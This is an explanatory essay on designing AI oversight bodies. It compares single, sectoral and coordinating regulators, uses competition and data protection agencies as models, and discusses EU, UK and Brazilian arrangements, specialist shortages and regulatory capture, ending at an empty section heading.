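# Designing independent AI oversight bodies: lessons from competition and data protection agencies

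## What an AI oversight body does, and why two older kinds of agency serve as models

An AI oversight body is a public body with legal powers to make or enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Union's AI Office, for example, supervises the companies that build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Governments more often give this work to an existing agency than create a new one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 bodies with some part in governing AI across twenty jurisdictions where no leading developer has its headquarters. Nearly four in five of those bodies existed before taking on that role.

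Governments choosing or designing such a body often look to two older kinds of agency. A competition authority reviews mergers and acts against cartels (secret agreements among rivals to fix prices or divide up customers) and firms that abuse their market power. A data protection authority enforces the law on how organisations collect and use personal data. *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026) describes its everyday work as issuing guidance, looking into complaints and imposing corrective measures. Both kinds of agency police powerful firms across the economy and have done so long enough to have a track record. How useful that record is for AI depends on what a government wants the oversight body to do.

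### The jobs

An AI oversight body can have seven powers: writing rules, registering or licensing systems, testing them, investigating firms, ordering changes, imposing fines, and hearing complaints. It can have some without the others.

Rule-writing comes first because a statute rarely contains enough detail to apply as it stands. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves much to an agency. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will have rulemaking authority. This is an odd place for the office, since the department normally regulates finance. Before the final amendments, the law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the department would oversee large AI developers in general, "not just those in financial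 services".

Registration lets a regulator know who is in the market, while licensing also bars a firm from selling until the regulator agrees. China's system falls between the two. Providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must file with the cyberspace authorities, and they had completed 796 filings by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Each live product must display its filing or registration number. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the authorities may take down a public service whose provider has not filed.

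Testing means examining the model itself, and it is the job least like anything the two older agencies do. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds: documents from the provider do not settle whether it complies with the law, or the Office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

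Investigations usually start with documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence in which the Office first demands documents and moves to evaluation only if they are insufficient. For AI systems in use, as opposed to the models underneath, the EU relies on national "market surveillance authorities", and the European Commission's *Article 74* sets a similar order. Providers must give these authorities access to their documentation and their training and testing data. An authority can get source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge compliance and that it has already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

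Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national authority that finds a breach can require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the AI system. If the firm does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* contains the equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

An oversight body can evaluate developers without having the power to fine them. The new office in New York evaluates developers, but the state's attorney general has to sue for penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National authorities in the EU can impose penalties themselves.

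Finally, an oversight body handles complaints. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*). The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not guarantee the complainant a ruling.

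Although an AI oversight body can in principle have a full set of tools, most of the bodies that governments have created specifically for AI lack enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues found that 48 percent of the 144 bodies they studied hold such powers, but only four of the 31 set up specifically for AI do. One of those four, Kenya's AI commissioner, exists only in a bill. Older agencies hold most of these powers, which is one practical reason to study them.

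### Two meanings of "horizontal"

The word "horizontal" is common in discussions of who should regulate AI, and it has two meanings. A horizontal law covers AI wherever it is used, whether in a hospital or a hiring office. A horizontal regulator, such as a competition authority, applies one set of rules across all sectors of the economy. A sectoral regulator, such as a banking supervisor, oversees one field.

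The EU's AI Act applies across sectors, but many agencies enforce it. Financial supervisors handle the AI that banks use to provide financial services, and product-safety authorities handle AI in the products they already inspect. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74 requires each member state to choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. Each country also names one authority as a contact point, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows that these vary widely in type. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, and Lithuania its telecoms regulator. Luxembourg has provisionally chosen its data protection commission, and Spain a new agency that deals only with AI.

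Britain has no general AI statute and relies on its existing regulators (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority, is horizontal in the sense that its mandate covers every industry in the country. Schwab and colleagues nevertheless classify its 2024 paper on AI foundation models as *sectoral*, because they sort documents by subject matter and the paper's subject is market competition. Both labels are correct, since one describes the agency's mandate and the other describes the paper's subject. A government that wants "a horizontal approach" therefore has to say whether it means the law, the agency or both.

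### A cartel case, from first report to final judgment

In September 2010 the German truck maker MAN told the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that it belonged to a cartel. MAN wanted immunity, because the first member of a cartel to come forward with enough evidence pays no fine. Every member knows this, so each has a reason to distrust the rest.

The Commission prepared in secret, and in January 2011 its officials searched the offices of several truck makers without warning. They spent most of the next four years on the evidence, and in November 2014 the Commission sent the companies a formal statement of its charges, to which they could reply. Five groups, including MAN, admitted taking part and settled in return for a 10 percent discount on their fines. In July 2016 the Commission found that they had coordinated list prices for medium and heavy trucks for fourteen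 years and had colluded on passing the cost of cleaner engines on to customers. The fines totaled €2.93 billion, but MAN, which would otherwise have owed about €1.2 billion, paid nothing.

Scania, a Swedish truck maker, refused to settle. The Commission continued the case against it alone and fined it €880.5 million in September 2017. Scania went to court, arguing among other things that the Commission could not judge it impartially after settling with its rivals on the same facts. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in February 2022, and the Court of Justice, the final court of appeal, dismissed Scania's appeal in February 2024, more than thirteen years after MAN's first report.

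Not every country follows this procedure. In South Africa, for example, one body investigates cartels and a separate tribunal decides the cases, whereas the Commission does both. The EU's procedure is still the most useful one to know, because countries now copy EU competition law more than any other, according to Columbia Law School's *Anu Bradford Co-Leads Groundbreaking Study of Global Competition Laws and Policy*. The finding comes from Anu Bradford and Adam Chilton, who lead the largest study of the world's competition laws.

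### A data protection complaint, from filing to final judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. On the same day, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained about Google to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. A French group, La Quadrature du Net, filed a complaint three days later on behalf of nearly ten thousand people. Both argued that Google lacked valid consent for how it used people's data, particularly to target advertising.

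The CNIL first had to decide whether it had jurisdiction. A company active in several EU countries normally deals with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, and Google's European headquarters were in Dublin. The CNIL concluded that the Dublin office did not make the decisions about the data processing in question at that time, so any national authority could act.

The investigation was simple. In September 2018 CNIL staff went through the steps of creating a Google account on an Android phone and recorded what a user would see. Important information was spread across several documents, sometimes five or six clicks away, and the box agreeing to personalised advertising was ticked by default. The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, at the time the largest fine under the GDPR. Google appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court,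 which in June 2020 upheld the fine and the CNIL's right to impose it.

This case took 25 months, while the trucks case took thirteen years. The size of the cases explains some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to how easy the evidence was to find. Anyone with a phone could see what Google was doing wrong, but the truck makers met in secret, and the Commission learned of the meetings only because an insider came forward.

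### How far the two kinds of agency have spread

Canada passed the first modern competition law in 1889 and the United States followed a year later, but few other countries did the same for most of the twentieth century. Russell Pittman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Antitrust Enforcement Around the World* (2025), counts only 12 competition regimes in 1970 and about 40 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The number then grew quickly, because former communist countries wanted to join the EU and many developing countries received World Bank or IMF loans, or signed trade deals with richer partners, that required a competition law.

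*Competition Law Gone Global* (Bradford, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) identified 135 jurisdictions with a competition law by 2010 and coded the laws of 131 of them (126 countries and 5 regional organisations). Data on what the agencies did, and with what resources, were harder to find, so a second dataset covers 100 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2010. It shows that a small group of jurisdictions carried out most of the enforcement. The number of jurisdictions with a competition law has risen slightly since. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles* (2025) puts it at around 140 countries, with Cambodia, Lebanon and Mauritania among the recent additions.

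Data protection law started much later and has spread further. Sweden enacted the first national law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, and the average number of countries added each year had risen from 3.3 over the long run to 5.4 since 2020 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Simpson's broader count, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, found data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, home to about 80 percent of the world's population.

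Data protection authorities are harder to count than data protection laws. More than 130 belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, their international association, according to its *Participation in the Assembly*. Membership is optional, so comparing that figure with the 172 countries that have laws does not show how many lack an authority to enforce them. Some countries do lack one, at least for a while. Simpson notes that Ecuador and Indonesia have only recently introduced agencies to enforce privacy statutes they already had.

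The two fields also differ in the total value of their fines. Competition authorities in the places covered by the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) imposed $7.7 billion in fines in 2025, though a few very large cases account for the increase from 2024. Fines under the GDPR totalled €7.1 billion over almost eight years, from May 2018 to January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026).

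### Why borrow from them, and the main doubt

The simplest argument for using these agencies as models is that they work across sectors, and AI is used across sectors too. A bank, a school and a police station can all use the same language model, and an agency that already deals with all three will not have to invent a way of doing so.

A second argument for these models is that regulators in both fields face firms that know far more than they do, and have developed ways to close part of the gap, such as immunity for the first to confess, surprise searches, protection for informants and duties to report. These methods spread between countries. The *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) of the International Competition Network, a forum for competition agencies, records training on raids with speakers from Korea, Mexico, Spain and Zambia, and a session on informants that discussed whether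 to pay them. In data protection, companies have to report their own data breaches, and DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to January 2026. The information gap is acute in AI because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, developers are the first to see safety problems and also decide whether to report them.

An AI oversight body will also have to say no to a ministry at some point, because governments buy AI, deploy it on their own citizens and sometimes invest in the companies that make it. Both kinds of agency have some experience with this. The Egyptian competition authority has led the Network's work on government measures that restrict competition, which includes cases from Egypt, Italy, Greece and Spain. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them, and the AI Act has extended that role to AI. These examples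 don't show how often agencies use such powers against their own governments, or whether they are free to. The Conversable Economist essay surveys Brazil, China, Egypt, India and parts of Eastern Europe and concludes that competition authorities there seem to have little independent power.

The main doubt about these models is that both agencies mostly act after the harm. The truck cartel ran for fourteen years before the raids ended it, and Google's users had already clicked "agree" when the CNIL examined the screen. People want much of AI oversight to happen before release, because a fine does little good once a dangerous capability is out. AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* draws a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose strength comes from its power to keep a drug off the market until it approves it. AI has no consistent approval requirement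 of that kind.

The doubt is weaker for merger control. Where it is mandatory, large companies have to notify a merger and wait for clearance before they complete it. *Global antitrust enforcement on the wane, OECD head says* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2025) reports OECD data showing that, over a decade, agencies brought fewer antitrust cases but reviewed more mergers. Rules for the largest digital platforms, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, also apply before any breach; CEPA's *The Brussels Effect Goes Global* notes that the Commission can require companies to prove how they will comply. Data protection has a milder version, since the GDPR makes firms assess risky uses of data in advance and consult the authority if the risk stays high. Merger review is probably the closest that either kind of agency comes to licensing an AI model. But it examines a transaction, using documents and market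 data, and a competition authority can do that without testing a product.

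## One regulator for all sectors, many sectoral regulators, or a coordinator

After deciding which powers AI oversight needs, a government must decide how many bodies will share them. For example, a hospital might buy software that ranks patients by urgency. Staff at a health regulator understand triage, staff at a data protection authority know the rules on patient records, and a machine-learning specialist could test whether the software does worse for some patients than for others. These people usually work for different bodies under different laws.

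Governments are trying four arrangements. They can create one new regulator for AI, widen the mandate of an existing data or digital regulator, leave AI to sectoral regulators that consult one another, or appoint a coordinating authority that writes common rules and covers whatever the sectoral regulators miss. Most governments combine two of these.

### A single new regulator

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for a single, independent AI oversight body with its own statute. The committee's main complaint about the present system, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but nobody coordinates them, so some people who are harmed get no redress.

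In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee proposes a new body that would be the central place to raise concerns about AI. The body would also monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish providers that break the rules. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants a regulator that can pull systems off the market, and a ban on developing very powerful AI that could escape human control. Requiring prior approval would go well beyond the usual practice of competition and data protection authorities.

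The word "single" is unclear, because the announcement does not propose to take banking from the financial regulators or broadcasting from Ofcom, the communications regulator. If those bodies keep their powers, Britain would have one AI regulator alongside all the others, and much of its work would be coordination.

For now the proposal has no legal force. The government promised legislation for the most powerful models in July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. It had two months to answer the committee. On 18 November 2026 a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release. Its summary recommends five approaches that should work together,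 ranging from a legal duty on developers to prevent harm to an international convention, rather than relying on one new institution.

Spain has come closer to the single-regulator design than Britain. It set up an AI supervision agency in 2023, although other Spanish authorities also supervise AI in their own sectors. Poland plans a Commission on Development and Safety of AI, and the lower house of its parliament passed the bill to create it in June 2026.

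### A wider data or digital regulator

Canada's federal government plans a powerful new digital regulator to oversee both online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, which found experts divided over the plan in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, an earlier attempt to legislate on AI directly, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It would have let the industry minister appoint an AI and data commissioner from within the ministry.

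Privacy regulation is a good starting point for AI oversight, but it leaves a lot out. Almost any system that judges people, whether for a loan, a job or a welfare payment, uses personal data, so a privacy regulator already has jurisdiction over part of it. An online safety mandate would also cover fake sexual images and harmful chatbots. Neither mandate covers a system that balances a power grid or a model's ability to write malicious code, so a government that relies on a digital regulator for AI would have to add those subjects by law.

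Cyprus has given its existing Commissioner of Communications all three jobs that the EU's AI Act assigns to national enforcers: supervising AI systems on the market, approving the organisations that certify them, and acting as the country's contact point. For a small country this is probably the cheapest design, because the office, legal department and budget line already exist.

### Sectoral regulators that consult one another

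Much of the appeal of Britain's present system is that it needs no new statute. In 2024 the government asked thirteen regulators to set out their approaches to AI. Four of them also meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection authority), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom. The forum has no legal powers and cannot overrule a member.

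Cooperation of this kind can work when one of the members has strong powers. In January 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. This looked good for privacy, but the competition authority worried that rival advertising firms would lose data that Google would still have, and opened a case. The two regulators published a joint statement on how their aims fitted together, and in February 2022 the competition authority accepted legally binding commitments from Google after consulting the data protection authority. Competition law made the commitments binding, and regulators without such a law would have had only the joint statement.

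When the forum was new, a House of Lords committee called it "a small step" and worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between its members, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. Lord Holmes goes further in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, arguing that having several regulators who know their own fields but not AI amounts, in practice, to having no competent regulator. He wants a statutory AI authority to coordinate them.

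Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, defended the present design in a Lords debate in June 2026, arguing that existing regulators should adopt common principles and weigh them against their current duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Under that approach, nobody has to decide whether a product "is AI" before working out who regulates it.

Britain has also tried a central adviser with no powers. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, concluded that the country did not need a new AI regulator but that the existing ones would struggle without guidance from a central body. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"* reports that the committee wanted the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to take this role and to have its independence protected by statute. The centre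 never got that statute, and in 2024 the government renamed it and kept it as a unit inside the science ministry.

### A coordinating authority over sectoral ones

In December 2024 Brazil's Senate unanimously approved an AI bill that would make one authority the coordinator. That authority would write general rules, while sectoral regulators would keep their own fields and meet in a standing council. Where a field has no regulator, the coordinating authority would write the rules and impose sanctions. Fines could reach 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

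This design differs from the British forum in its power to fill gaps. A firm that sells AI for tenant screening, for example, may belong to no regulated sector, but it would still have a regulator under the Brazilian bill.

In December 2025 Brazil's executive sent Congress a second bill, which would set up a National Artificial Intelligence System coordinated by the data protection agency, the ANPD. The executive probably sent its own bill because a senator had introduced the original, and under the constitution only the president can propose bills that give new duties to federal executive bodies.

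Neither bill is law. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the lower house planned a vote on the main bill for 27 May 2026, then postponed it repeatedly because of political deadlock and the October elections. The law firm also reports that the medical council, the telecoms regulator and the securities commission have each gone ahead with AI regulation on their own while the coordinator waits for its statute.

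### The EU's mixture

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can supervise the system too.

Suppose an Irish employer buys a tool for ranking applicants from a Spanish firm, which built it on an American company's model. The AI Office oversees the American company's model, while national authorities oversee the tool and the employer's use of it. If the tool seems to reject women unfairly, an equality body can demand the documents that the AI Act requires. If those documents don't show whether it does, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Data protection authorities keep their powers over the applicants' data.

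Representatives of all the member states coordinate through an AI Board, which advises but does not decide cases. National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the EU's AI Act. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had named neither. All 27, however, had listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. Those lists gave existing bodies some extra rights to information, whereas naming an enforcer means deciding which agency gains power over the others.

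*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study with data up to July 2025, partly supports that reading. It attributes the delays to disputes over who would get which powers (reportedly the case in France), slow parliaments (Luxembourg), and politics (Germany, which had held early elections).

The table below uses the Future of Life Institute's country entries to group the 21 countries with at least a partial plan by the kind of body that leads or would lead.

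| Lead body or contact point | Both authorities named | Partly named or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Communications or network regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital or technology agency | Denmark, Malta | Netherlands, Slovakia |
| Government minister | Hungary, Ireland | |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | |
| New body for AI | | Poland, Spain |
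| Consumer protection body | | France, Latvia |
| Data protection authority | | Luxembourg |

Communications regulators lead in nine of the 21 countries, perhaps because they employ engineers and have long experience of inspecting equipment. Only Luxembourg has chosen its data protection authority to lead, and no country has chosen its independent competition authority. France's lead body has "competition" in its name but is a directorate of the economy ministry. So European governments have rarely given the leading role to the two kinds of agency that people hold up as models. Data protection authorities often have a smaller role. In Denmark and Malta they supervise some AI systems, and under the Dutch draft law the data protection authority would share coordination with the digital infrastructure inspectorate.

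These counts are uncertain. The Institute puts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law in force since August 2025 names the authorities. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. The Danish law may cover only the parts of the Act that applied when it passed. In Germany, the bill appointing the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still had to pass parliament in June, but by July the agency was already explaining the role of the German contact point on its web page *Single Point of Contact*.

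Researchers also disagree about what counts as centralised. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped the 27 EU countries and three neighbours, and found that 67 percent spread enforcement over existing bodies while eight countries (26.7 percent) concentrate it in one main body. The eight include the Netherlands, whose draft law gives the work to ten sectoral authorities, and Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which by the Institute's account had not yet appointed anyone. Countries do seem to prefer spreading the work, but the exact percentages depend on how one reads unfinished government plans.

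### Knowledge of the sector

Defenders of sectoral regulation say a general AI regulator would not understand medicine or banking well enough to write sensible rules. Brazil offers a small test, since its sectoral regulators have written AI rules without a coordinator.

The medical council's resolution, adopted in February 2026, makes the physician the final authority on diagnosis and treatment and forbids AI systems to give a diagnosis directly to a patient. The rule draws on the council's knowledge of clinical practice. The telecoms regulator, Anatel, wrote eight principles, including reliability, fairness, non-discrimination, privacy and transparency. None of these is specific to telecoms, so a coordinator could have written them once for all sectors, including hospitals and banks.

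Sector knowledge is a strong reason to let sectoral regulators write rules about how professionals use AI, a weak reason to let them set general principles, and a weaker one to let them regulate the underlying models. A bank and a clinic may use the same language model. If it invents facts, the fault is the same in both places, but each regulator sees only the part that reaches its own field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a related complaint about British law, which mostly applies when someone uses AI. The burden then falls on the user, who did not design the system and often cannot inspect it.

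### Gaps between mandates

A gap can appear because no regulator covers an activity, or because the regulator that covers it lacks a necessary power. The two kinds of gap need different remedies, and much of the British argument depends on which kind matters more.

Some British gaps are of the first kind. Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that it is a sectoral regulator whose powers over AI reach only the sectors it already supervises. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office cover the whole economy, but only for discrimination and personal data. If an ordinary employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants badly, without discriminating or misusing their data, no regulator is clearly responsible. A single AI regulator would cover the case, as would a coordinator with the gap-filling power in the Brazilian bill. A forum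 of existing regulators would not, because it gives its members no powers beyond those they already have.

Other gaps come from missing powers. The committee found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. Parliament could give those powers to a new body or to existing regulators, so people who agree with Harper can accept the committee's finding and still oppose a new regulator.

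Giving sectoral regulators the power to test AI works better for AI in a particular product than for general-purpose models. A medical regulator could test medical AI, but when thirteen sectors use the same model, it is hard to say which of their regulators should test it. Either one regulator tests it for the rest and so becomes a coordinator, or several do and the developer has to repeat the same test. The EU avoided this problem by making one office responsible for general-purpose models.

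### Conflicting decisions

Two regulators can reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct. The best-known European example involves competition and data protection agencies. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from combining its users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless the users freely agreed. The authority treated the practice as an abuse of market power and relied partly on the GDPR. Facebook objected that a competition authority had no authority to apply privacy law.

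The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that a competition authority may examine whether a firm has broken the GDPR when it needs the answer to decide a competition case. The authority must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling on the privacy question, though it can still draw its own conclusions about competition. If it is in doubt, it must consult the data protection authority and may proceed alone only if it gets no answer within a reasonable time.

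This solution avoids the cost of merging agencies. Each regulator decides its own question, and the law determines whose answer prevails. However, establishing the rule took more than four years and a ruling from the EU's highest court. A legislature that puts AI under several regulators can write the same rule into the statute at the start. Without such a rule, a voluntary forum depends on its members' goodwill, as the House of Lords committee feared.

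A single regulator avoids conflicts between agencies, but when aims conflict it still has to decide, for example, whether a privacy gain is worth a loss of competition, or whether publishing a model's safety tests would help attackers. It may make those decisions in private. Two regulators that disagree in public are slower, but outsiders can see what is at stake. Lobbyists can also concentrate on a single regulator, although small separate regulators may be easier to influence one by one.

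### Cost to firms

Businesses tend to dislike having many regulators, and the EU has many for AI. Cabas Arráiz catalogued 72 bodies with a role under the AI Act. The law firm CMS counts almost thirty times as many in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, presumably because it includes the inspectorates that check toys, machines and medical devices, which may now contain AI. CMS warns of regulatory fragmentation. Ireland alone named 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025) and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them.

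The AI Act requires each country to have a single contact point, so a firm does not have to find out which authority to call. The same number of authorities can still investigate the firm, however, and they may interpret the law differently.

The effect of a single AI regulator on compliance costs depends on the firm. A start-up that sells the same chatbot to banks, clinics and schools would gain, because it could ask one body what the rules are. A bank would probably lose, because it would have a new regulator while still answering to its financial supervisor for everything it does, including automated lending decisions. The drafters of the EU AI Act seem to have considered this when they left oversight of banks' AI in financial services to the financial supervisors.

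In Brazil, the law firm TozziniFreire advises companies to map the AI rules of each sector they work in while they wait for the general law. A hospital has one new resolution to read, but a software firm with customers in several regulated sectors has to read the rules for each, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. A coordinator that writes common definitions and one reporting form would help these firms most, without requiring any regulator to give up authority over its sector.

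### Too few specialists

People who can examine an AI model are scarce, and companies pay them more than governments do. British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that resources were their greatest hurdle and that new legal powers alone would not be enough (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). The EU has the same problem. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate staff, money and equipment, but sets no minimum (ai-act-law.eu, *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*). The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

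Spreading specialists across many regulators can leave none of them able to audit a complex AI system. In an invented example, a country has ten regulators with six AI specialists each. An audit takes a team of eight to test the model, examine the training data, check security and document evidence that will hold up in court, so no regulator can carry one out. If the country puts all sixty specialists in one unit, they can form seven teams.

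Less drastic steps recover much of the loss. If the ten regulators form five pairs, each pair has twelve specialists and can field one team, so the country can run five audits at a time. If they stay separate, each needs two more people to field its own team, and a country with this shortage could not find the twenty specialists required.

The benefit of pooling staff depends on the size of the team an audit needs. If an audit took six people, each regulator could run its own, and pooling would produce the same ten teams. Pooling matters most when each regulator has slightly too few people to do the work alone. Testing a frontier model is probably work of this kind, but checking whether a small firm's chatbot tells users that it is a machine is not.

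One objection to a central pool is that its eight AI specialists may know nothing about the bank or hospital they have come to audit. They might find that a triage system gives older patients lower priority and be unable to say whether this is bias or good medicine. But if two of the eight auditors should be people who know the sector, each regulator can add two of its ordinary inspectors to its six specialists and audit by itself, which makes the case for the pool much weaker than it first appeared. The pool would still be more resilient, because a regulator with exactly six specialists has to stop auditing when one of them takes a job at an AI company, whereas a pool of sixty could carry on.

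A central unit of pooled experts also needs legal powers, because expertise alone gives it no right to inspect a company. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has an international reputation for testing advanced models, but developers work with it voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The British regulators that can compel firms to hand over evidence lack enough experts to interpret it.

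The law can connect specialists to a regulator without merging the two, by letting the specialists enter firms under the regulator's authority and report to it. In the EU's version, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to sixty independent experts for two-year terms. The panel supports the AI Office and can help national authorities that ask, while those authorities keep the power to order a firm to change its system. This gives small countries access to expertise they could not hire, but outside experts on call cannot replace staff who can spend months on one case.

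Borrowing technical support also creates coordination problems. The Brazilian data protection agency is running a trial in which three volunteer companies test AI products under its supervision until December 2026, with technical support from an AI centre at the University of São Paulo. The agency's first monitoring report, in July, found that communication between the companies and the centre needed to improve, even with only three companies taking part. If ten regulators asked for seven teams, someone would have to decide which three wait, and a forum without powers could not enforce that decision.

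## How firms and governments capture a regulator

The number of regulators also affects how easily outsiders can steer them. Regulatory capture occurs when outsiders steer a regulator's decisions toward a private or political interest and away from the regulator's legal purpose. Companies could capture an AI oversight body by getting it to accept their own safety tests without checking them. A government could capture it by getting it to ignore a system that the tax office uses on citizens.

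A government can capture a regulator without any help from industry, but most research on capture is about companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which leaves out capture by governments. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) gives the example of Ukraine's electricity reform. Minenergo, the state body in charge of the sector, made sure that the national dispatch centre did not cut off politically influential customers who failed to pay their bills. This hurt the power companies, so industry influence cannot explain it.

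The parts of a government rarely agree on what they want from a regulator. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, treat the state as many bodies, each with its own constituency. An industry ministry that wants to attract data centres and a justice ministry that worries about biased software would press an AI oversight body in opposite directions.

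Protecting a regulator from capture by government can make capture by firms worse. If ministers cannot dismiss a regulator, they will find it harder to protect their friends, but a regulator who wants to do favours for companies also has less to fear. Companies sometimes want regulators for protection against politicians. Aubert and Laffont note that American firms asked for some of the early regulatory agencies, partly to escape extortion by local officials.

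### Why a small industry can defeat a large public

The best-known theory of industry capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. Most people now associate him with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article.

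Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought industries usually prefer protection to cash because cash attracts new firms that want a share. US quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

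Voters put up with this because each loses so little. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and fewer would change their vote over it, since they choose a representative on many issues. The refiners, however, had good reason to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. A politician who refused favours to ten industries would make ten determined enemies and get little thanks from anyone else.

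The largest firms do not necessarily gain the most. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would suggest.

In AI, Stigler's theory applies most obviously to licensing. A licence that costs a start-up as much as a large laboratory protects the laboratory from competition. But a rule can protect both established firms and the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that drug approval and the American bank rules of 2010 may do good on balance. Both also impose high fixed costs, which large firms bear more easily, and many small banks have closed or been sold since the bank rules came in. A barrier to entry is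 therefore weak evidence of capture unless the rule also fails to achieve its purpose.

### Later jobs and better pay

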